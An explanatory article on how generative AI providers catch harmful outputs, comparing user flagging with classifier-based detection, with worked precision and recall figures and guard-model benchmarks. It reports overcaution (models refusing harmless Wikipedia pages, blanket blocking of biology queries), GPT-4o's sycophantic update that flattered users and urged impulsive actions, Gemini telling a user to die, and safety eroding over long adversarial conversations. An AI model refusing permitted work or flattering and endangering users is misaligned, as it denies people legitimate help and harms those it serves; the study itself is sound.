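# User reports and automated detection in the moderation of generative AI outputs

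## Generative AI outputs and the two ways of catching bad ones

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request, and whatever they return to a user is called an output. These systems include general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, image generators, and companion apps in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner. Most outputs are harmless, but some threaten the reader, give dangerous medical advice, sexualise a real person or help somebody commit a crime. Moderation means finding such outputs and acting on them, whether by blocking a reply, restricting an account or changing the system. The company that runs the service (the provider) can search for bad outputs itself, and it can let users report the ones they see.

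In November 2024, a student named Vidhay Reddy was asking Google's Gemini chatbot about preventing elder abuse when it replied with a series of insults that ended, "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please." Google later said the reply violated its policies, CBS News reported in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Reddy told CBS News that he had used the chatbot several times before without trouble.

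Gemini has safety filters against violent and disrespectful conversations, but they did not block the message. Because the chat was private, only Reddy and his sister, who was with him at the time, could have noticed it. She posted the chat log on Reddit, where it went viral, according to TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* Google said it had acted to prevent similar outputs.

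The problem would have been obvious to Reddy, but other harmful outputs read like good advice. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Search Engine Journal, Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous. Google disputes the reporting and says many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots. A patient would have had little reason to complain about the answer, and specialists objected to it because journalists had asked them to review it.

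A provider can learn of such cases in three ways. In platform-driven detection, the provider's software and staff search for problematic outputs without waiting for a complaint. Much of this depends on safety classifiers, which are models that score content for a category of harm. In user flagging, a user marks or reports a particular output as problematic. Collective reporting pools reports from many people so that somebody can notice a shared fault and act on it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposed a formal version of collective reporting, starting from the premise that one bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, but an accumulation of similar ones may.

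OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists human review as a separate method, alongside proactive detection and user reports. But in practice it is mostly a second step, in which staff look at what a classifier or a user has already flagged.

### When each method can act

A provider can start preventing bad outputs before the system generates anything, by training the model to refuse certain requests and by scanning the requests themselves. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help planning violence. OpenAI also runs automated tools over prompts, uploaded files and the model's replies, and may warn the user or stop the model from answering.

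The next chance to catch a bad output is during generation. OpenAI describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, so a service can withhold an output before anyone receives it. Users can't help catch bad outputs at either stage because they haven't seen them yet.

After the output arrives, the user can flag it. Detection also continues and can now cover more than one message. OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations, and its reviewers look at the surrounding exchange and at patterns of behaviour over time.

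Some outputs reach people who never used the generator, as when a user sends a friend a link to a chat or posts a generated image on a social network. OpenAI accepts reports about shared chats and runs a public web form for reporting content. But a stranger who sees a harmful image on a social network is more likely to complain to that network. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) cites a case from earlier research in which Taylor Swift's fans reported sexual deepfakes of her to X, where the images were circulating. A report like that can get the post taken down without the maker of the image generator hearing about it.

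User flagging cannot prevent the first exposure to a bad output, because users can report an output only after they see it. Reddy had already read the message by the time he could have flagged it. A flag can only help the same user later or help other users.

### How a chatbot output differs from a social media post

Most of what researchers know about flagging comes from social media, where moderation has two phases. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes them as *ex ante* moderation, which happens before publication and relies largely on automated filters, and *ex post* moderation, which happens afterwards, with user reports playing a key role. Generative AI relies more on the first phase. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two media feature by feature and finds that generative AI systems tend to moderate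 before the user receives anything, and mostly out of sight. People may notice that a post has been deleted, but a model that avoids a subject just gives a different answer, often without a reason.

Authorship also differs. A social network passes on what one person wrote to another, whereas a chatbot is, in Appel's terms, itself the conversation partner. A network can punish the person who wrote a post that breaks its rules, but if a chatbot insults a student who asked about elder care, the provider's own system wrote the insult and there is no outside author to punish. Providers' published sanctions still look much like those of a social network. OpenAI's listed enforcement actions include closing accounts, issuing warnings, blocking the sharing of content and removing forum posts. These all act on users or on the circulation of content, while correcting the model is a separate task.

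One person usually uses a chatbot at a time, so most outputs have a single reader. Social media flagging relies heavily on bystanders, and these outputs have none. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged social media posts, most of them from marginalised groups. The interviewees flagged partly out of what the researchers call generalised reciprocity, reporting posts on other people's behalf and expecting others to do the same, so that shared spaces would stay clean. The sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to show how common this motive is, but the motive depends on a shared space. In a private chat, only the person who typed the request can report the output. If that person wanted the harmful output, they won't report it. If the output harms a third party, such as the subject of a deepfake, the victim won't see it until somebody shares it.

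There are exceptions, where moderation has more in common with the older kind. OpenAI runs a feed where users publish posts and collect likes, and a store for customised versions of ChatGPT. In both, strangers can come across the same item. AI Overviews appear on a public search page, where different people may get similar answers to similar questions.

The last difference is that a report about a chatbot's reply may be evidence of a fault in the model. On a social network, a valid flag identifies one bad post, and removing the post largely deals with it. Removing a chatbot's reply after someone has read it achieves very little, and the model may produce something similar for the next person. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case from April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their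 doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

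Deleting individual replies would not have fixed this. Dai and colleagues regard the public complaints as essential to the outcome, because enough people posted about the same problem for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI's own account mentions user feedback as one signal among several, so it is hard to say how much the complaints contributed. Users also contributed to the problem through a training signal the update had added, which was based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this signal probably amplified the shift, since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

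Appel argues that, for regulation, the differences between the two media are mostly of degree. That may be right for questions such as transparency or political bias, but it seems to understate the differences for reporting. A reporting system that relies on many strangers seeing the same item works differently when only one person sees each item and the model is what needs fixing.

### What a flag expresses and what it hides

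Flags in chatbots come from social media, and they have some of the same well-known weaknesses. In the standard analysis, *What is a flag for?* (2014; in print 2016), Crawford and Gillespie argue that flags serve a platform in two ways. Practically, they spread the labour of policing an enormous quantity of material among users, who act as "a volunteer corps of regulators". Rhetorically, they let a company present its decision to remove or keep a contentious post as the wish of its community.

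A flag lets a user express little more than an objection. On Vine, a former short-video service, users could report a video with one click but could not give a reason or withdraw the report. YouTube offered menus and sub-menus, a field for the time at which the offending material appeared, and a 500-character text box, but users still had to fit their complaints into the company's categories. They had little room to convey how serious the problem was, and no option for content that was troubling but worth keeping.

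Crawford and Gillespie were at least as interested in what flags conceal. Several Facebook users once flagged a picture of two men kissing, a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, as graphic sexual content. Facebook took it down, then restored it and apologised after a public controversy. Nothing in the flags distinguished a concern about explicit images from an objection to gay couples. People also flag as a prank, to hurt a competitor, or as part of an organised campaign. Those who see something and do not flag it may approve of it or not care, or they may be offended but not know about the button or think it useless. The platform sees only the number of views and cannot infer people's reasons from it.

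American law helped shape the arrangement. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many claims over content they did not help create, and a parallel copyright rule protects sites that do not know about an infringement. Crawford and Gillespie explain that this gave sites little incentive to look for problems before users reported them. A generative AI provider is less clearly protected, because its own model creates the content. Appel counted liability among the legal questions still unsettled in 2024.

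A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply conveys about as little information as a click on Vine. The user may have found the answer false, rude, too long, or too cautious. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the feedback tools in 32 generative AI products and found that they were often hard to find and often used unclear terms.

The silence of users who don't flag content is even harder to interpret with a private chatbot than on a social network. A social network can compare the number of flags on a video with its number of views. A private chatbot reply has only one view, so the provider has to group similar replies before the comparison is useful, and must decide which replies count as similar. Crawford and Gillespie's favoured remedy, an open discussion page like Wikipedia's, also suits chatbots poorly, because someone would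 have to publish the conversation for a flagged reply to be debated in public.

### Measuring what detection catches

A few standard measures help compare detection with flagging. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are harmful, and a classifier marks 40.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier marks the output | 16 | 24 (false positives) | 40 |
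| Classifier lets it pass | 4 (false negatives) | 956 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an acceptable output that the classifier marks as harmful. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful output that it fails to mark. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that a method catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of marked outputs that are harmful, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 2%.

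The threshold is the score above which the classifier blocks an output or sends it to review. Raising it generally increases precision and reduces recall, while lowering it generally does the reverse. With a higher threshold, for example, the classifier might catch only 12 of the 20 harmful outputs and wrongly mark 4 acceptable ones, which would raise precision to 75% and reduce recall to 60%.

The base rate matters just as much, and the provider has less control over it. If only 2 outputs in 1,000 are harmful instead of 20, and the original classifier is just as accurate on both harmful and acceptable outputs as before, it still catches 80% of the harmful ones. But it also still wrongly marks about 24 acceptable outputs per 1,000, so precision falls to roughly 6%, and a reviewer would open about sixteen marked outputs to find one harmful one.

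Calculating these measures also requires knowing which outputs are harmful. Staff can check the 40 marked outputs, but the 4 harmful outputs that the classifier missed are among the 960 unmarked ones. A provider that reviews only marked outputs will never count them. To find them, it has to sample the unmarked outputs or hear from someone who has read one of the 4.

Suppose users flag 7 of the outputs that the classifier let pass, and 1 of the 7 is harmful. Recall rises from 80% to 85%, but reviewers have 7 more items to read, 6 of which are harmless, and one user has had to read a harmful message before anyone could act on it. Whether the extra catch is worth the added reviewing and the user's exposure to harm depends on how bad the message was and whether it revealed a fault that would have affected other people.

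## How automated detection works and what it misses

OpenAI and Anthropic check for harmful content in several layers, so an output that passes one check may still fail a later one. OpenAI's April 2026 safety post describes the layers around ChatGPT and focuses on violence. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) covers misuse more generally.

### The pipeline, layer by layer

The first layer is the model's training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse help with violence but still answer historical or educational questions about it, leaving out operational detail where necessary. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls the general approach safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest cautiously. Anthropic trains Claude similarly and revises the training when later layers detect bad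 outputs. It also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on replies about self-harm, so that Claude would not simply decline to talk.

If training fails and the model complies with a bad request, nothing in the reply marks the failure, so separate classifiers check the user's request and the model's output. One such tool, OpenAI's moderation endpoint for developers, takes text or an image and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of several categories, such as violence, sexual content and self-harm. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) infer from earlier research that ChatGPT runs such a check on both the prompt and the reply, and shows the reply only if it passes.

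Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each looking for one type of violation during the conversation. They process trillions of tokens (word fragments), so they must use little computing power. When a classifier flags a violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, or stop the reply. According to Anthropic, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and a blocked request may go to a less capable model.

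Hash matching looks for material that somebody has already identified. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and the provider compares the hashes of uploaded images with those of known child sexual abuse images. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. A newly generated image has no entry in the database, so hash matching can do little to detect abuse material in a model's own outputs.

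Blocklists work on a similar principle. OpenAI mentions them without giving details, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes one version, in which the company and its search provider block web addresses that carry illegal or prohibited content.

Checking one message at a time can miss a pattern that spans several, so some tools analyse more text at once. OpenAI lists reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, among its detection tools. In May 2026 it also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier conversations. A specially trained model writes them in rare high-risk cases, and ChatGPT can draw on them later. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. This can reveal, for example, an automated influence operation in which each request looks ordinary on its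 own.

The last layer concerns the account. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether flagged activity breaks the rules, needs closer investigation or can be dismissed. A ban may extend to the same person's other accounts, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These bans cover every breach of its terms, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure how much harmful content the company found.

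### From a score to a decision

If a reply scores 0.7 for violence, a threshold of 0.6 blocks it and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. The provider can choose a different threshold for each category, or use a low one to send replies to review and a higher one to block them.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the score is an accurate probability *p* that an output is harmful, a miss does harm *M*, and a wrongful block does harm *B*. The expected harm is *pM* if the provider lets the output through and (1 − *p*)*B* if it blocks the output. Blocking does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the provider should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though most of what it blocks may then be harmless. Real scores are seldom accurate probabilities, and people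 disagree about how bad each error is, but the formula shows why a provider might block many harmless outputs on purpose.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get past. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, so many people with ordinary health questions got answers from a weaker model. A new cybersecurity classifier blocked one reported method of evading the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging requests more often.

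Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an updated classifier had cut these biology diversions by about 85% in testing. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, produced new training data and retrained it. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have let more benign requests through, but it would have missed more harmful ones. A classifier that better distinguishes benign from harmful requests can reduce wrongful blocks without increasing misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders can see only the improvement in wrongful blocks.

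### How guard models score in tests

The two companies describe their pipelines without giving precision or recall for their classifiers. Most public numbers come from tests of guard models that anyone can download. *Exstill* (2026) compared six of them on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks in six languages. Its developers' larger guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. One Qwen3Guard version was within a point of the developers' guard on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, yet it flagged more than twice as much harmless content. The developers have an obvious interest in this result, but the gap is still a good reason not to choose a guard by F1 alone.

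Results also depend on what the test counts as harmful. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rules from 17 regulatory documents to build a benchmark of 20,000 test items in 13 language settings. They wrote each item in its own language instead of translating it from English. Some items are direct requests that break a rule, and others disguise the same intention as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. The hardest are borderline responses from a language model. The table shows how many of the harmful items several guards caught, alongside their average F1 on six older benchmarks.

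| Guard | Direct requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Responses caught | Average F1, older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0.57 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 30% | 16% | 3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% | 0.69 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 24% | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the rule | 94% | 72% | 44% | 0.71 |
| BabelGuard-7B, given the rule | 99% | 97% | 49% | 0.82 |

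Omni-moderation, the model behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint, caught almost nothing here, but its score on the older benchmarks shows that it detects the harms it was built for. Many of the new rules come from AI regulation and fall outside its categories. The last two guards in the table accept a written rule as input along with the item, and the researchers gave them the relevant rule. BabelGuard is the researchers' own model, trained on requests from the same benchmark. Even so, both guards missed more than half of the harmful responses.

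Reading a rule also slows the check. Gpt-oss-safeguard needed about 13 seconds per item on a single graphics processor, compared with a third of a second for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Faster hardware would help, but 13 seconds is a long delay for a check that must finish before the user sees a reply. Gpt-oss-safeguard also wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless direct requests.

Some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what is harmful. Five language models supplied the benchmark's labels, and individual human annotators agreed with only 73% of the labels on responses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another guard model, similarly argues that a benchmark inflates the apparent miss rate by labeling benign content as harmful. The model's developers benefit from this argument, but it is plausible.

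BabelGuard's F1 for responses varied only from 0.62 in German to 0.68 in French and Spanish, which suggests that a guard trained on native text can perform about equally well across widely spoken languages. Other guards seem to perform less evenly. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which tested classifiers on Polish, found that multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16–17% of prompts under their own policies. Annotators checked only texts that at least one classifier had flagged, so the study could not measure recall.

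### Harm spread over many messages

A conversation can become dangerous even when a check of each message finds nothing wrong. Allan Brooks, a Canadian ChatGPT user, came to believe over weeks of conversation that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, though a single encouraging reply would have looked harmless. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

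Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this decline in three openly available models. A second model played a user who kept pushing for harmful content, and a classifier judged every reply. On the first turn, 85–100% of replies were safe. This fell to 38–61% by turn 11 and 15–44% by turn 101. The experiment used only two harmful prompts, so the exact rates may not generalise. It also tested the models' trained refusals without the separate classifiers that a commercial service would add.

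Those classifiers vary widely in accuracy on long conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested guards on dialogues written by people and measured how often each one scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, separating the conversations almost perfectly when it received the whole exchange, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695.

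### False statements about real people

Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a named teacher was convicted of theft. The sentence contains no threat or insult, and it would read the same if it were true. Nothing in it matches what a safety classifier for violence or hatred is designed to flag.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma-27B, a guard model from Google, on requests for misinformation. The model marked 6% of the English requests as unsafe, 3% of the Urdu requests and none of the Igbo requests. A version of Llama Guard did considerably better. The requests covered misinformation in general. A false claim about a private person is probably even harder to detect, because the facts are less likely to be in the guard's training data.

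A stricter model that can't check facts blocks true statements along with false ones. In tests by Dai, Lurie and colleagues, GPT-5 refused to repeat Wikipedia's "Tech bro" page, citing recent claims about real people that it could not verify, but it repeated many other pages containing similar claims.

### Meaning that depends on context or dialect

Some harmful messages use innocent words. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a submission from a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption reads "- 6 million", followed by a juice-box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The picture makes the meaning fairly clear, but a filter that checked only the caption could miss it.

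Automated detection can also wrongly flag a slur when a group uses it about itself or quotes it. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes informal tests, begun in 2023, in which OpenAI's moderation blocked a Malcolm X quotation containing a racial slur but gave no warning about a line with a slur against Chinese people. Those tests used GPT-4 and are weak evidence about current systems. But the same word can still be an insult from one speaker and a reclaimed label from another, and a typed prompt may not reveal who is speaking. Dai, Lurie and colleagues cite several audits of social media in which automated moderation was more likely to wrongly flag speech by or about marginalised groups.

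### Harms that have no category yet

A classifier with fixed categories can flag only the harms its developers thought to include. Omni-moderation's results on BabelSafe are an extreme example. A more familiar example is a companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to depend on it. Its messages may be affectionate and contain no violence, sexual content or harassment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* now names emotional reliance on AI as a focus of the company's safety work, alongside self-harm and psychosis.

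Open-ended monitoring can shorten that delay. Anthropic instructed its model for summarising computer-use sessions to look for harmful behaviour beyond the types listed in its specification. The model then flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the specification had not mentioned. This is encouraging, but such attempts are easy to recognise as harmful once a system looks beyond its list. A general instruction to look for harm seems less likely to catch flattery or emotional dependence, because many users enjoy both.

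### Harm that depends on consent

An image generator may produce a realistic picture of a woman in underwear. The picture may harm nobody if she made it for herself, but it is abuse if a classmate made it without asking her. The two images can be identical, and so can the prompts, because the classmate can claim to have permission.

A provider can avoid having to judge consent by refusing every sexualised image of a real person, but this safety margin also blocks images of people who did consent. It also requires the system to detect that the person is real. A classifier may recognise a celebrity, but it has no general way to tell a private individual's face from an invented one if the user supplies only a photograph and says the person is fictional.

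### The evidence on wrongful blocks

Outsiders can study over-blocking more easily than misses, because they can send harmless text and count the refusals. Dai, Lurie and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat them, running the test every two weeks in the summer of 2025. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, and DeepSeek's rate was in between. The researchers also gave the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flagged 2.4%.

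Violence accounted for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags. The flagged pages included a biographical account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and a description of human rights violations in Turkmenistan. OpenAI's guidance distinguishes neutral descriptions of violence from extremely graphic ones, so these flags look like errors even by the company's own standards.

Refusal rates differ widely between subjects, which an average does not show. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China. Refusal rates can also change without notice. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20%. Because that rise came from only two pages and models can answer the same prompt differently each time, the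 researchers reran several prompts. GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen, refused "History of abortion" in all 100 attempts and the unrelated "Skilled worker" in none. OpenAI had announced no change of policy, and the cause remains unknown.

Some of these refusals may not have been moderation. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the page's length, although the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. The rates also don't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly blocked, because few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopaedia article.

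*Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2026) analysed 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps, with a sample from each topic read by hand. Of the reviews about content policy and censorship, 55% were dissatisfied and 28% were positive. Among those that mentioned filters, 77% expressed frustration. The most common complaint, at 29%, was that the app blocked harmless prompts. Another 23% objected that it prevented mature or violent stories, and 6% said it failed to stop inappropriate content.

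The samples were small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The figures also do not show that wrongful blocks are five times as common as misses, because people notice a block immediately but may never find out that a convincing answer was false. The reviewers used their own judgment about which prompts were harmless, and some providers would disagree.

### Which misses better models can reduce

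Detectors are improving quickly, and several of the weaknesses above may shrink. After its May 2026 updates, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, which were built around difficult cases, and the company gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, testers had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the safety summaries, which suggests the summaries did little to worsen those chats.

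Better models should also reduce wrongful blocks, as the retrained biology classifier did, and they can adapt faster to new categories of harm. Zhao and colleagues tested an early version of BabelGuard on rules kept out of its training. It caught 27% of harmful responses without the relevant rule and 42% when given the rule with the response. A provider can therefore improve detection of a new harm by writing a rule before retraining the model, though BabelGuard still missed most of the harmful responses in that test.

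All of these improvements make better use of information the system already has, but sometimes that information doesn't include the deciding fact. A system can look up some public facts. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* tested a pipeline that checks statements against retrieved documents, and the pipeline's error rates varied considerably with the language of the statement. For an accusation against a private person, there may be no document to retrieve.

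A provider can collect some outside facts in advance. It may be impossible to tell from the wording of a question about a virus whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or a would-be attacker, and Anthropic plans to give researchers wider access through a separate trusted-access scheme. Collecting such facts about everyone who might appear in a generated picture or a false story is much harder, because they may not use the service and the provider has no reason to contact them until somebody reports the output.

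## The volume of outputs and the limits of human review

A human reviewer can sometimes supply the judgment that software lacks, but no company could employ enough people to read everything its chatbot writes. OpenAI said in July 2025 that users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Users also made more than 700 million images in little over a week after ChatGPT gained a new image generator in March 2025, according to the company. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so both figures are probably too low by now.

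A service that answers 2.5 billion prompts a day with one reply each would need five million reviewers to read every reply, if each reviewer could judge 500 a day. Classifiers reduce this work by flagging only some replies for review, and the number flagged depends mostly on how often they mistakenly flag harmless ones.

### Why most alerts can be false alarms

Let *N* be the number of outputs in a day, *b* the base rate, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of acceptable outputs that the classifier wrongly marks. There are *Nb* harmful outputs, and the classifier catches *Nbr* of them. There are *N*(1 − *b*) acceptable outputs, and it wrongly marks *N*(1 − *b*)*f*. Dividing the catches by all the marked outputs gives the precision:

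precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

*N* cancels out, so small and large services with the same rates have the same precision. But the number of alerts grows with *N*, and so does the number of people needed to read them.

This example uses assumed rates, not measurements from any company. A service produces 2.5 billion outputs a day, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier that screens them has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier catches 237,500 of the 250,000 harmful outputs and misses 12,500. It also wrongly flags about 2.5 million acceptable outputs. Precision is therefore just under 9%, so a reviewer would open eleven or twelve alerts, on average, to find one harmful output.

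If each reviewer handled 500 cases a day, spending less than a minute on each, the company would need about 5,500 reviewers at work every day to clear the queue. With a five-day week, it would need to employ about 7,700. Only the false-positive rate varies in the table.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Reviewers at work each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 million | 0.9% | 50,500 |
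| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 8.7% | 5,500 |
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 49% | 1,000 |

Even the 1% in the top row may be hard to reach on difficult text. The best guard model in the *Exstill* comparison wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless items. The rate in real use should be much lower, though, because benchmarks deliberately include harmless items that look harmful, while ordinary traffic is largely recipes, emails and code.

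Lowering a classifier's threshold to improve recall can add far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 95% to 99% but doubles the false-positive rate to 0.2%. The classifier then catches 10,000 more harmful outputs a day but raises 2.5 million more false alarms, or 250 for each additional harmful output it catches.

A second, slower check can shorten the queue before human review. Gpt-oss-safeguard took about 13 seconds per item on one graphics processor. At that speed, processing all 2.5 billion daily outputs would require roughly 376,000 processors, but processing only the 2.7 million alerts would require about 410. If the model dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the harmful outputs, about 950 reviewers could handle the remaining alerts, nearly half of which would be harmful. But it would also dismiss about 11,900 harmful outputs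 that the first classifier had caught, almost doubling the total number missed.

More reviewers would not help much with missed outputs either. In the original example, the 12,500 missed outputs are among almost 2.5 billion unmarked ones, or about one in 200,000. A reviewer reading 500 random unmarked outputs a day would find one roughly every 400 working days. A company can use random samples to estimate how much it misses, if the samples are large enough, but it can't rely on them to find individual cases.

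### What companies have published

Most providers keep their classifiers' error rates private. In a recent exception, OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for an image classifier for child sexual abuse material. A model card describes how a model was trained, how well it performs and where it fails. The classifier is meant to detect images that nobody has identified before, including AI-generated ones, which hash matching misses.

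OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

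The number of harmless images that reviewers open may fall by more than 48%. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new tool would flag 520 and still find about 200 abusive ones, so reviewers would open about 320 harmless images instead of 800, a 60% drop. The exact percentage depends on the old tool's precision, which I have assumed here for illustration.

Precision depends on the images used to measure it. OpenAI trained and evaluated the model partly on access-controlled material from past cases, through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Testers can measure recall well on a labelled collection like this because they know which images are abusive. But abusive images are far more common in case files than among ordinary uploads, so precision on case files would be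 a poor guide to precision in use. To measure precision in use, someone has to review what the classifier flags on a live service.

Some of OpenAI's early partners reported figures on the classifier's performance. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This measures precision, but only for the images with the highest scores. Another partner, invideo AI, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That is a different measure, because a ban also depends on the company's rules and the account's other activity. SafetyKit reported a recall figure, saying that the tool detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children.

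Average recall can hide large differences between groups of victims. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other reported racial groups. Per 1,000 abusive images, the signal would miss about 387 tagged as showing Black children, compared with 97 to 155 for each of the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and point out that nobody can tell whether other classifiers are better, because their developers do not publish comparable figures.

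Error rates also help a company decide where to put its reviewers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* argues that a team that knows its classifier is weak on certain images can send more of them to people. A team without error rates may set its thresholds wrongly and waste reviewers' time. OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

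According to the *Safer Impact Report 2026* (2026) from the nonprofit Thorn, customers ran 318.5 million lines of text through its detection product, Safer, in 2025. Safer classified 1.3 million of them, or 0.4%, as suspected child exploitation. At that rate, 2.5 billion outputs a day would produce 10 million daily alerts. The comparison is loose, because Thorn's customers include ordinary platforms and may scan their riskier text first, but it suggests that the example's figure of 2.7 million alerts is not implausibly high.

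The base rate also varies considerably by problem. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. UnHerd (2025) wrote of more than a million "suicide-tinged chats weekly", but OpenAI had counted people, who may each have several such chats.

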